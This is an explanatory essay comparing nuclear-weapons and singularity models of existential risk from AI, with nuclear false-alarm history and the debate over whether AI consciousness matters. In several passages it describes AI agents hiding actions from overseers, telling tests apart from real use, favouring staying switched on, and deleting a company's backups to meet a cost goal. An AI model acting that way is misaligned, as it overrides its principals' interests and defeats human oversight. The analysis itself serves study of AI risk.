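# Existential risk from AI: the nuclear weapons model, the singularity model and their critics

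## The two models of existential risk from AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested as early as 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect them to take control, as Vold and Harris recount in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021). For decades academics wrote little about the risk. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

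People who take the risk seriously disagree about where it comes from. On what may be called the nuclear model, AI threatens humanity roughly as nuclear weapons do: people build something powerful, put it into service, and may lose control of it. The AI need not be conscious, or even smarter than its makers. On the singularity model, the danger comes from a technological singularity, in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses human ability and the usual ways of steering events stop working. Neither name is standard, and many people hold parts of both views. Someone who holds the nuclear model will worry about which permissions a company gives its AI next month, while someone who holds the singularity model will worry more about when AI will start to do AI research on its own.

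### Catastrophe, agents and loss of control

Nearly everyone who studies existential risk agrees that it includes human extinction. Most definitions, Vold and Harris note, also include outcomes that leave survivors but permanently limit what humanity could achieve. A global catastrophe is serious worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the two by how many people a disaster would affect, including future generations, and how badly. An existential disaster is at the extreme of both measures. This distinction matters for nuclear war. Vold and Harris call the world's nuclear arsenals a clear global catastrophic risk, but the experts they cite give human extinction from nuclear war a relatively low probability.

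An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. For example, a system that reads an inbox, writes and sends the replies, and updates the calendar is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts one email on request is not. A deployed agent is one that people use for real work with real permissions, rather than one in training or under test.

Much of the careful evidence comes from tests and may not apply outside them. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated none of them highly on whether its findings would hold in real-world use. Models also now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety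 Report 2026* (2026), so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. In its plain sense, it means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer stop, correct or confine it in time to prevent harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), similarly describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Other definitions are much stricter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of Bengio and colleagues, which requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible". If an agent wipes a hospital's records in the four minutes before an engineer cuts its access, that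 is a loss of control in the plain sense but not in the stricter one, because the engineer regained control.

Uuk and colleagues describe a scale that helps separate these cases. In "deviation", the harm is small and easy to interrupt. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it. In "strict" loss of control, the harm is severe and hard to interrupt. Existential outcomes mostly fall in the strict category, though strict loss of control would not necessarily cause extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for futures in which people survive but stay marginalized indefinitely, which would still be an existential disaster on the broader definition.

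Uuk and colleagues also separate passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In the active kind, the system itself gets around human oversight.

### The nuclear model

The nuclear model has no agreed founding text. Its premises turn up separately, in the work of people who may well reject the others. Put together, they run like this:

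1. What makes an AI system dangerous is its capability and its access. Consciousness does not.
2. People will deploy agents that have both capability and access.
3. Human control over those agents can fail.
4. Such a failure could be as destructive as a nuclear war.
5. Nuclear weapons are therefore the right guide to the risk from AI.

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped push for the 2023 statement, holds at least part of premise 1. He told the Associated Press that AI systems need not be self-aware, or set their own goals, to threaten humanity. Vold and Harris likewise leave consciousness out of their main argument. They also draw on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued in 2019 that AI had done little serious harm so far partly because most systems worked in virtual worlds or laboratories and could change little outside them. An agent with live accounts and tools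 has already lost some of that protection. Vold and Harris add that even a narrow system could pose an existential risk if its domain were critical enough, such as military decision-making, and its aims ran against human interests.

The claim that people will deploy such agents is an unqualified prediction, whereas premises 3 and 4 use only "can" and "could". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does not go quite as far as this prediction. It notes that loss of control could occur because people deliberately release highly agentic systems. Vold and Harris, following Bostrom, point to competition as the reason people would do so. In a tight race, a developer that pauses to add safety controls would probably lose its lead to a rival that skips them.

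Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025, well behind the models of late 2026, and they report that several of the properties were trending upward. A simpler, older and more general reason for doubting human control is that people often cannot predict or interpret what AI systems do. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some of its successful moves surprised the engineers who had built it.

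The biggest jump in the argument is from lost control to destruction on the scale of nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, comes closest to holding premise 4. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Vold and Harris, by contrast, call the existential risk from uncontrolled AI possible but very unlikely, and say that it depends on what an advanced system would be motivated to do and how much power it would have to change the physical world. If nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, then a failure "as destructive as nuclear war" is a global catastrophe, and calling it existential requires a further argument.

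Premise 5 does not follow from the other four. A large asteroid could do more damage than any nuclear war, but we would learn nothing about arms control from it. The engineer Masoud Makrehchi still comes close to holding the premise. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, though not in its physics, because both can do irreversible harm and have peaceful and hostile uses. But this is only one of his three lenses, alongside the Industrial Revolution and the history of computing, and he thinks the treaties that worked for arms control may be too slow for AI.

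### The singularity model

"Singularity" has meant so many things that some critics doubt it means anything. The best attempt to sort this out for outsiders is probably a 2016 report by Amnon Eden for the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He and his colleagues had spent years inviting supporters and critics to answer one another in print. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that all the careful accounts have three elements in common: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. With his account of the danger added, they give the model its premises:

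- **A.** AI will come to exceed the best human performance in nearly every field (superintelligence).
- **B.** Progress will speed up on the way there and beyond (acceleration), chiefly because AI systems will improve AI systems.
- **C.** Past some point, human affairs will no longer continue in a form that people can foresee (discontinuity).
- **D.** A superintelligence indifferent to people could destroy humanity or its prospects, and this is the main risk from AI.

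The word "main" in premise D belongs to the model. Eden himself does not rank the risks that way.

Eden uses "superintelligence" to mean minds so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ scores become uninformative. Acceleration is harder to define because different authors mean different quantities, and evidence that one is speeding up is not evidence that the others are. The mathematician I. J. Good meant intelligence itself, and his argument that machines would design ever better machines is the origin of what people now call an intelligence explosion. Ray Kurzweil measured computations per second per dollar, and Robin Hanson looked at economic growth.

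Eden explains discontinuity by comparing the singularity to a black hole. An outside observer can see nothing past a black hole's event horizon, and a singularity would hide the future in the same way. The idea is rather loose, since some accounts have the change take hours and others decades. It is also possible to accept acceleration and superintelligence without discontinuity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson does so, seeing no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones in cosmic evolution.

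Eden notes that the word "singularity" also covers a scenario, usually a hopeful one, in which people enhance their own minds with technology. Only the AI version is a model of existential risk from AI. Eden also argues that AI could destroy humanity without malice, as hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. Serious writers on the subject reject the film plot in which robots come to hate people.

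Eden and Makrehchi each hold parts of both models. Eden concludes that the risk of AI is "essentially like the risk of *any* powerful technology". His examples are atomic energy, which governments restrict by treaty, and recombinant DNA, where scientists meeting at Asilomar in 1975 agreed to hold off on certain experiments and wrote safety guidelines for the rest. He prefers the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets loose a force he cannot command, to that of the killer robot. This view is very close to premise 3 of the nuclear model. It fits a little awkwardly with another passage, where Eden reports that most research finds it difficult, if not impossible, to control agents more intelligent than their makers, a problem reactors don't pose. Makrehchi finds no true singularity in history but thinks AI carries "singularity-class tail risks", meaning unlikely outcomes of that extreme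 kind.

The overlap goes deeper than a few shared examples. Vold and Harris lay out what they call the control problem argument, and most of its steps would suit either camp:

- It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
- People may be unable to control such a system.
- Its intelligence guarantees nothing about its goals, since a very capable system could pursue almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
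- Whatever its goal, it is likely to want certain things along the way, such as more resources, and these can put it at odds with people (the instrumental convergence thesis).
- So it is possible to build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

Early versions of the argument assumed that an AI would gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion. Vold and Harris explain that more recent versions don't need this assumption, because people have their own incentives to keep improving AI and a system might not need to be superintelligent to be a threat. The two models differ mainly on whether the dangerous advantage comes from the power and access that people hand over or from a process of self-improvement that outpaces them.

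### What the 2023 statement claimed

The *Statement on AI Risk* is the best-known text that mentions AI and nuclear war together, and people often read more into it than it contains. In 22 words, it says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It gives no probability or date, does not say how extinction would happen, and proposes no remedy. It lists pandemics and nuclear war as other risks that deserve priority, without claiming that AI resembles either.

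The statement was deliberately brief because Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about the likeliest dangers and the best responses. He told The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". The approach succeeded in attracting signatories as different as Kurzweil, one of the great popularizers of the singularity, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Because the statement was written so that people who disagreed could sign it, a signature is no evidence for either model.

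According to O'Brien, some critics complained that warnings like this from the makers of AI hyped their products and drew attention away from present harms. That is a reason to discount some of the signatures, but it does not show that the warning is false. Hendrycks said nobody was claiming that the chatbots of 2023 posed such a danger.

The press release went further than the sentence it announced. Besides the headline about scale, it mentioned J. Robert Oppenheimer and the early debates over atomic energy, and called for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

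### Size, mechanism and policy

People use the nuclear comparison to make separate claims about how much harm AI could do, how that harm would happen, and what to do about it, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The simplest claim, about size, is that an AI disaster could kill as many people or destroy as much as a nuclear war, by whatever route. The Center for AI Safety makes a claim of this kind in the headline of its press release.

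A claim about mechanism has to show that things would go wrong in a similar way. Vold and Harris think AI arms races and AI weapons have a good deal in common with nuclear weapons, but they regard the control problem as new because it did not exist before people began to build intelligent systems. This is a difficulty for the nuclear model, which puts lost control at the center, because a warhead has no goal and takes no steps of its own toward one. Someone defending the model could reply that the similarity lies in the people, since in both cases fallible organizations look after something they must not mishandle.

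AI could also help to start an actual nuclear war, which is a causal link between the two technologies rather than an analogy. Vold and Harris give the example of AI surveillance that lets one state find another's missile submarines. This would weaken deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening retaliation.

Sam Altman of OpenAI was among those who proposed an international regulator modeled on the UN's nuclear agency, according to O'Brien. Hendrycks drew a different lesson from the nuclear comparison. He wanted conversations like the ones nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built the bomb. Makrehchi points out a practical problem with copying arms control. Fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while an AI model can be distributed cheaply once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are out.

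## Why nuclear weapons are an existential risk and how control over them nearly failed

Scientists agree less about how dangerous nuclear weapons are than most people assume. In a large nuclear war, blast and heat could kill hundreds of millions of people. The argument that such a war could threaten humanity as a whole depends mostly on the later effects of smoke from the fires.

### From detonations to famine

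Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traces the chain of events from the first detonation. The heat can ignite materials kilometers away, and the blast damages buildings in ways that start more fires. Given enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upward. Soot in the lower atmosphere settles or washes out in rain, usually within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. The land below cools quickly, rainfall changes within about two weeks, and crops can fail in countries that had no part in the war.

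In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modelers put numbers on the later links, from soot to food. They ran six amounts of soot through their models, each matching a possible war. (A 15-kiloton warhead is roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb.)

| Soot, million tonnes | War | Warheads | Direct deaths | People without food at end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
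| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | US, Russia and others | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the last case, the air over the world's croplands cools by as much as 14.8 °C. By comparison, the global average during the last Ice Age was about 5 °C below today's. Crop calories fall by around 90 percent within three or four years, and famine kills about fifteen times as many people as the weapons do.

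These figures depend heavily on how people would behave. The modelers assumed that countries stop trading food, that everyone has eaten the stored food by the end of the first year, and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive by feeding them properly and giving everyone else nothing. They left out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods such as seaweed, all of which might save lives. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, stronger ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, which would increase deaths. In the 47-million-tonne case, 2.5 billion people starve if borders are closed, but in the same models there would be enough food for everyone if the whole world shared it equally, wasted none at home and gave people all the crops now fed to animals.

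### How much soot would rise

The modelers took the amount of soot as given, but most of the dispute is about how much would get high into the atmosphere. Researchers largely agree that a lot of soot there would cool the planet substantially, as Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling since the early 1980s, when they coined the phrase "nuclear winter". Scientists at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, chiefly Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have mostly thought it unlikely or unproven. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the Livermore physicist Edward Teller argued bitterly about it during the Reagan years. Teller didn't directly deny the cooling, but he thought the uncertainties were too large for anyone to know whether it would happen.

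Ross suspects the laboratories of having an interest in the answer, because a first strike is a poor basis for strategy if the smoke from a successful one would starve the country that launched it. Some researchers call this "self-assured destruction". Even if he is right, the laboratories' motives are not evidence about how a modern city burns. Ross clearly sympathizes with the university scientists, though he grants that neither camp has been politically neutral.

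The National Academies committee didn't decide which studies were right. It did no modeling of its own and concluded that the uncertainties accumulate at every step, with some of the largest in the fires themselves. Nobody knows very well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, how much soot modern materials give off, or how much of it rain would remove as it rises. The committee also considered some past studies too extreme. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the last row of the table, although the committee warned that the true number could be well above or below any baseline. At the report's launch, the National Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

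None of this evidence shows that a nuclear war would cause human extinction. Even the worst case in the table leaves roughly a billion people with enough to eat, and Australia's farms would fare far better than most. The models describe a global catastrophe with no precedent in recorded history. It would become an existential disaster only if something further happened, such as survivors never managing to rebuild, which climate and crop models can't predict. The National Academies study also left out radioactive fallout. Nuclear war is an existential risk in the sense that nobody can rule out an existential outcome, which fits the low probability of extinction that Vold and Harris found among experts.

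### The false alarm of 1979

A nuclear war could begin without anyone wanting one if a government mistakenly believed an attack was on its way. Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines could have taken less, so there was very little time to check whether a warning was real.

Early on November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same information appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's staff couldn't tell at once that the warning was false, so they started the procedure for responding to a mass raid. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone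 Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that the false alarm went no further because the other command posts received some data straight from the sensors and did not rely entirely on NORAD's computers. His memo is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but radars and satellites that were working normally showed none, and officers began to notice the mismatch within a minute. The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, and they judged the warning false in under six minutes. Nobody convened the next level, a missile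 attack conference, which would have included the president.

Accounts still differ on some details. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. According to the heading of a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown had access to the classified record, but he was also trying to reassure Carter.

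According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. The cause was probably messier than in the popular story, in which a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) describes a new test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain, which should prevent the same mistake.

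### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from a new network of early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

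Petrov couldn't order a launch. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that five missiles made no sense as a first strike, since an attacker would want to destroy as much as possible at once. He also said that he didn't trust the new system and that ground radars had shown nothing, but he admitted that he hadn't been certain. Investigators eventually concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

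In 1979 the error arose in a computer that received the sensors' data, so anyone with a direct line to the sensors could find it quickly. In 1983 the sensors themselves were wrong, and the radars that could have contradicted them couldn't see a missile until it came over the horizon. For some minutes, the response to the alarm depended mostly on Petrov's judgment. How close this came to war is uncertain. Most of the story comes from Petrov's own interviews, and the commanders above him might well have waited for the radars too. But they probably had little patience that autumn. In November, while NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack, Soviet forces in East Germany kept nuclear-armed aircraft on alert around the clock, as Jones and Hoffman describe in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*.

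### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows so quickly from the last that people have little time to pause or improvise. A university is complex, but there is usually time to correct a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system works, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices can increase the risk, since they add parts and connections.

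A false alarm in June 1980 fits this description closely, because a feature meant to make the warning system more reliable produced the false warning. NORAD sent a constant stream of test messages to the other command posts to prove that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On June 3 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's displays showed two missiles coming, and then many more, and it sent its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's staff saw nothing unusual, because they had no display of what their own system was sending out. This account comes from a Senate investigation by Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

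A false alarm during Carter's presidency illustrates tight coupling. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told his colleague Robert Gates that Odom had once woken him at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were in flight. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to decide on retaliation. Odom then called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

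The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to the night of the 1979 alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. A figure of 2,200 is consistent with a chip inserting stray 2s, but 250 is not.

In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected to a new option in the US war plan for launching missiles while an attack was still on its way. He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that US missiles were under attack. Launching on warning also tightens the coupling, because it removes the option of waiting to see whether anything explodes.

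### Have the safeguards worked?

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases came from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. A test tape had been simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the satellite for the missile. In 1979, simulated data caused a much bigger alarm at NORAD. Sagan argued that military organizations learn poorly from such episodes because they would rather blame a cheap chip or a careless technician than the design of the system. He also thought the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

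Officials drew nearly the opposite lesson. Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm gave "considerable reassurance", since people had caught the mistake and no irreversible action had followed. Hart and Goldwater denied that the 1980 alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. Their figures show that few warnings escalated. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about odd readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached a threat assessment conference, and none reached a missile attack conference. Researchers at Berkeley found similar habits on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, where redundancy, constant training and a willingness to speak up kept serious accidents very rare. No country has started a nuclear war by accident since 1945.

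This record of catching false alarms is strong, but it consists mostly of single faults caught while nobody expected a war. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the skepticism in 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. Officers would find it harder to be skeptical in a crisis, when an attack is plausible and each side is watching the other prepare. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert by raising their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Decades without an accidental war rule out a high yearly risk, though there could still be a low one.

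### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a government might use the risk of losing control to make its nuclear threats believable. If a leader threatens to start a nuclear war over one city, the other side has good reason not to believe it, because carrying out the threat would be suicide. But the leader can credibly do something that makes war a little more likely, such as putting bombers on alert or sending troops to a place where shooting might start. After that, no one fully controls whether war comes. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

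Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning a dispute at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It would never choose the war, but it might take a step with a 0.5 percent chance of causing one, because the expected loss is only 5. A rival that would also lose 1,000 should back down if the dispute is worth less than 5 to it. If the dispute is worth more, the rival may respond with a risky step of its own, and the two sides then compete over who will tolerate more danger.

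Schelling's threat only works if control can fail. It also gives leaders a reason to put their forces on alert in a crisis, when people are most likely to believe a false alarm. Schelling wrote a good deal about preventing accidents, but his argument means that a government can fully understand the danger and still decide to increase it.

### What the nuclear model takes from this history

Nobody at NORAD in 1979 wanted a war, and neither did Petrov. People who hold the nuclear model think an AI disaster could likewise begin with an ordinary mistake, made by people with ordinary aims who only partly understood the system they were working with. On this view, a disaster doesn't require malice in either a person or a machine.

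Owning nuclear weapons does not protect a country either. In the worst soot case, the change in climate and the loss of trade alone cut the food available in the United States and in Russia by about 99 percent in the second year. On the nuclear model, a company or government that loses control of an AI agent could likewise be among its victims. Self-interest should make it careful, but the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened even though the nuclear powers had the same incentive.

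Fixing one fault in a warning system doesn't end the danger. Hart and Goldwater praised NORAD's repairs but predicted more false alerts. Ross notes that the newest US land-based missile, the Sentinel, should remain in service until about 2075, and until then somebody will have to judge correctly whether a warning is real. A deployed AI agent poses a similar risk for as long as it keeps its permissions, even if it has behaved well so far.

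## Whether AI consciousness matters to the threat

A nuclear warhead is dangerous even though it has no thoughts or feelings. The first premise of the nuclear model is that an AI system's danger likewise comes from its capability and access, not from consciousness. This is less obvious for an AI agent than for a warhead, because an agent does things like make plans and cover up mistakes, which we explain in people by their wants and beliefs. The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine without consciousness can't have real wants or beliefs, so it can't turn on us of its own accord.

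### Experience, access and situational awareness

*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste chocolate. A toaster presumably has none. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues distinguish phenomenal consciousness from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, but note that writers use both terms inconsistently.

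A system has what the philosopher Ned Block calls *access consciousness* when information inside it is available to guide reasoning and action, whether or not any experience comes with it. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, thinks most recent AI systems trivially have something like this, since the result of one computation serves as the input to another. For example, an AI booking agent uses information in this way when it finds that a flight is full and looks for a later one.

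*Situational awareness* is a system's usable information about itself and its circumstances, such as which model it is, what tools it has and whether somebody is testing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that researchers measure it purely by behavior. They check whether a model reports facts about itself correctly, recognizes its context and adjusts what it does. A model could pass all these checks without having any experiences. Bengio and colleagues were describing situational awareness when they reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

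Every agent needs something like access consciousness, because it has to use what it finds out to carry out a task. How much situational awareness a dangerous agent needs depends on the harm. An agent that wipes a hospital's records by mistake needs none, and might even make the mistake because it has none, by treating the live database as a test copy. An agent that hides its actions from its overseers for weeks would need a lot. Neither agent obviously needs phenomenal consciousness, the kind people argue about when they discuss premise 1.

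### VanRullen's two axes

Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist who also works on AI, defines existential risk as the threat from a system with both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. He excludes misuse because the danger then comes mostly from the user. He also assumes that conscious AI is possible, since it could pose no risk if it were impossible.

VanRullen considers intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, to be separate from consciousness. The two seem to increase together in animals, so people expect AI to become conscious as it becomes more capable, but he thinks they are confusing the two properties. He draws intelligence and consciousness as the axes of a graph and argues that, to a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence and doesn't change with consciousness. The graph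 illustrates his view and isn't based on measurements.

VanRullen doubts that today's language models have experiences. He thinks experience requires *grounding*, or knowing how symbols and sensations relate to one another and to action. People connect the word "chocolate" with a taste, a smell and perhaps a grandmother's kitchen, while a language model learns it from the words that appear around it. He admits that he can't prove this. But if he is wrong and current models are already conscious, humanity's survival so far shows that AI consciousness doesn't lead directly and immediately to extinction.

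VanRullen's main support is a thought experiment about a method that makes an AI conscious without changing its intelligence, like the fairy's wand that brings Pinocchio to life. If someone used it on a system about as clever as a mouse, the system would become conscious but no cleverer, and it is hard to see how it could then threaten humanity. VanRullen places current AI roughly at this level. That is difficult to defend for the models of late 2026, but the thought experiment works for any weak system.

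VanRullen quotes an example from Stuart Russell about what consciousness would add to a powerful system. Suppose you analyze a program and find that running it will destroy humanity. If you then learn that the program will also be conscious, your prediction stays the same. This is convincing if you have already worked out what the program will do, but nobody can do that for a large AI model. People have to predict its behavior from more general facts, and whether it is conscious could be a useful one if consciousness tended to go with kindness or unusual ability.

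One possibility VanRullen considers, which he calls *alignment by consciousness*, is that experience would make AI safer. Empathy involves sharing another's feelings, so an AI probably needs feelings to have empathy, which might make it reluctant to hurt people. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano goes much further and calls machines without this capacity "sociopaths". VanRullen knows of two companies that want to promote artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk. He claims only that it could help, and notes that the human record isn't encouraging, since conscious beings built the nuclear arsenals.

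The other possibility is *conscious supremacy*, the hypothesis that some abilities, such as careful reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, work only in a conscious system. Developers who wanted those abilities would have to build conscious AI, on purpose or by accident, and the most dangerous systems would all be conscious. Premise 1 would then need a qualification. The abilities would still cause the harm, but keeping AI unconscious would also keep it too weak to threaten humanity. There is little evidence either way. Models have become much better at reasoning without most developers trying to make them conscious, but under this hypothesis developers could have made them conscious by accident.

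### Searle's objection

Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. He was already famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. Searle thought that computers were in the same position, and his argument against Bostrom runs roughly as follows:

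1. Superintelligent computers could set out to destroy us only if they had real malicious motives.
2. Real motives require consciousness.
3. Computers aren't conscious. People design them to behave as if they had beliefs and desires, but they have none.
4. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will rise up and kill us by themselves.

Searle denied that IBM's Deep Blue had literally played chess when it beat Garry Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of the board or of anything else. He anticipated the reply that only behavior matters, and agreed that behavior is enough for flying a plane or driving a car. But he argued that if we fear a malicious machine, the malice has to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

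Searle thought computers could be dangerous, and he found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they could recognize. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, reads him as accepting that computers, like fire, nuclear reactions or any other tool, can be dangerous when misused. So he could have accepted much of the nuclear model, but he rejected the idea that a machine might become a threat without anyone intending it to.

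Searle's argument works against anyone who thinks machines will come to hate us, but not against Bostrom, who never said they would. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behavior. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risk from advanced AI, is the fullest reply. Searle didn't mention two relevant passages from Bostrom. In one, Bostrom wrote that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning the felt qualities of experience. In the other, a footnote, he wrote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about something, seemed irrelevant to his concerns.

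Bostrom's argument depends on a process that predicts the outcome of each action it could take, scores the outcomes and carries out the action with the highest score. Suppose a company sets an agent to cut its storage bill and scores it only on the money it saves. Deleting old drafts would save $200 a month and deleting the backups would save $900, so the agent deletes the backups. It needs no wish to hurt the company and no conscious experience to do this. Russell, whom MIRI quotes, makes the general point that if a goal leaves out some of the things people care about, a system that optimizes for the goal will often push those things to extreme values. The same kind of process can also favor staying switched on, because an agent can't finish its task after it is shut down.

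Software without motives has already done serious damage. In 2012, faulty trading code at the firm Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and cost the company $440 million. This is good evidence for premise 1, but it is poor evidence for anything like a machine takeover because the code didn't resist anyone. Searle could have called it ordinary human error. A defender of Searle could say the same of a much more capable system, because people wrote its goals and are to blame. That may be right about responsibility, but it wouldn't make the system less dangerous if no one could switch it off.

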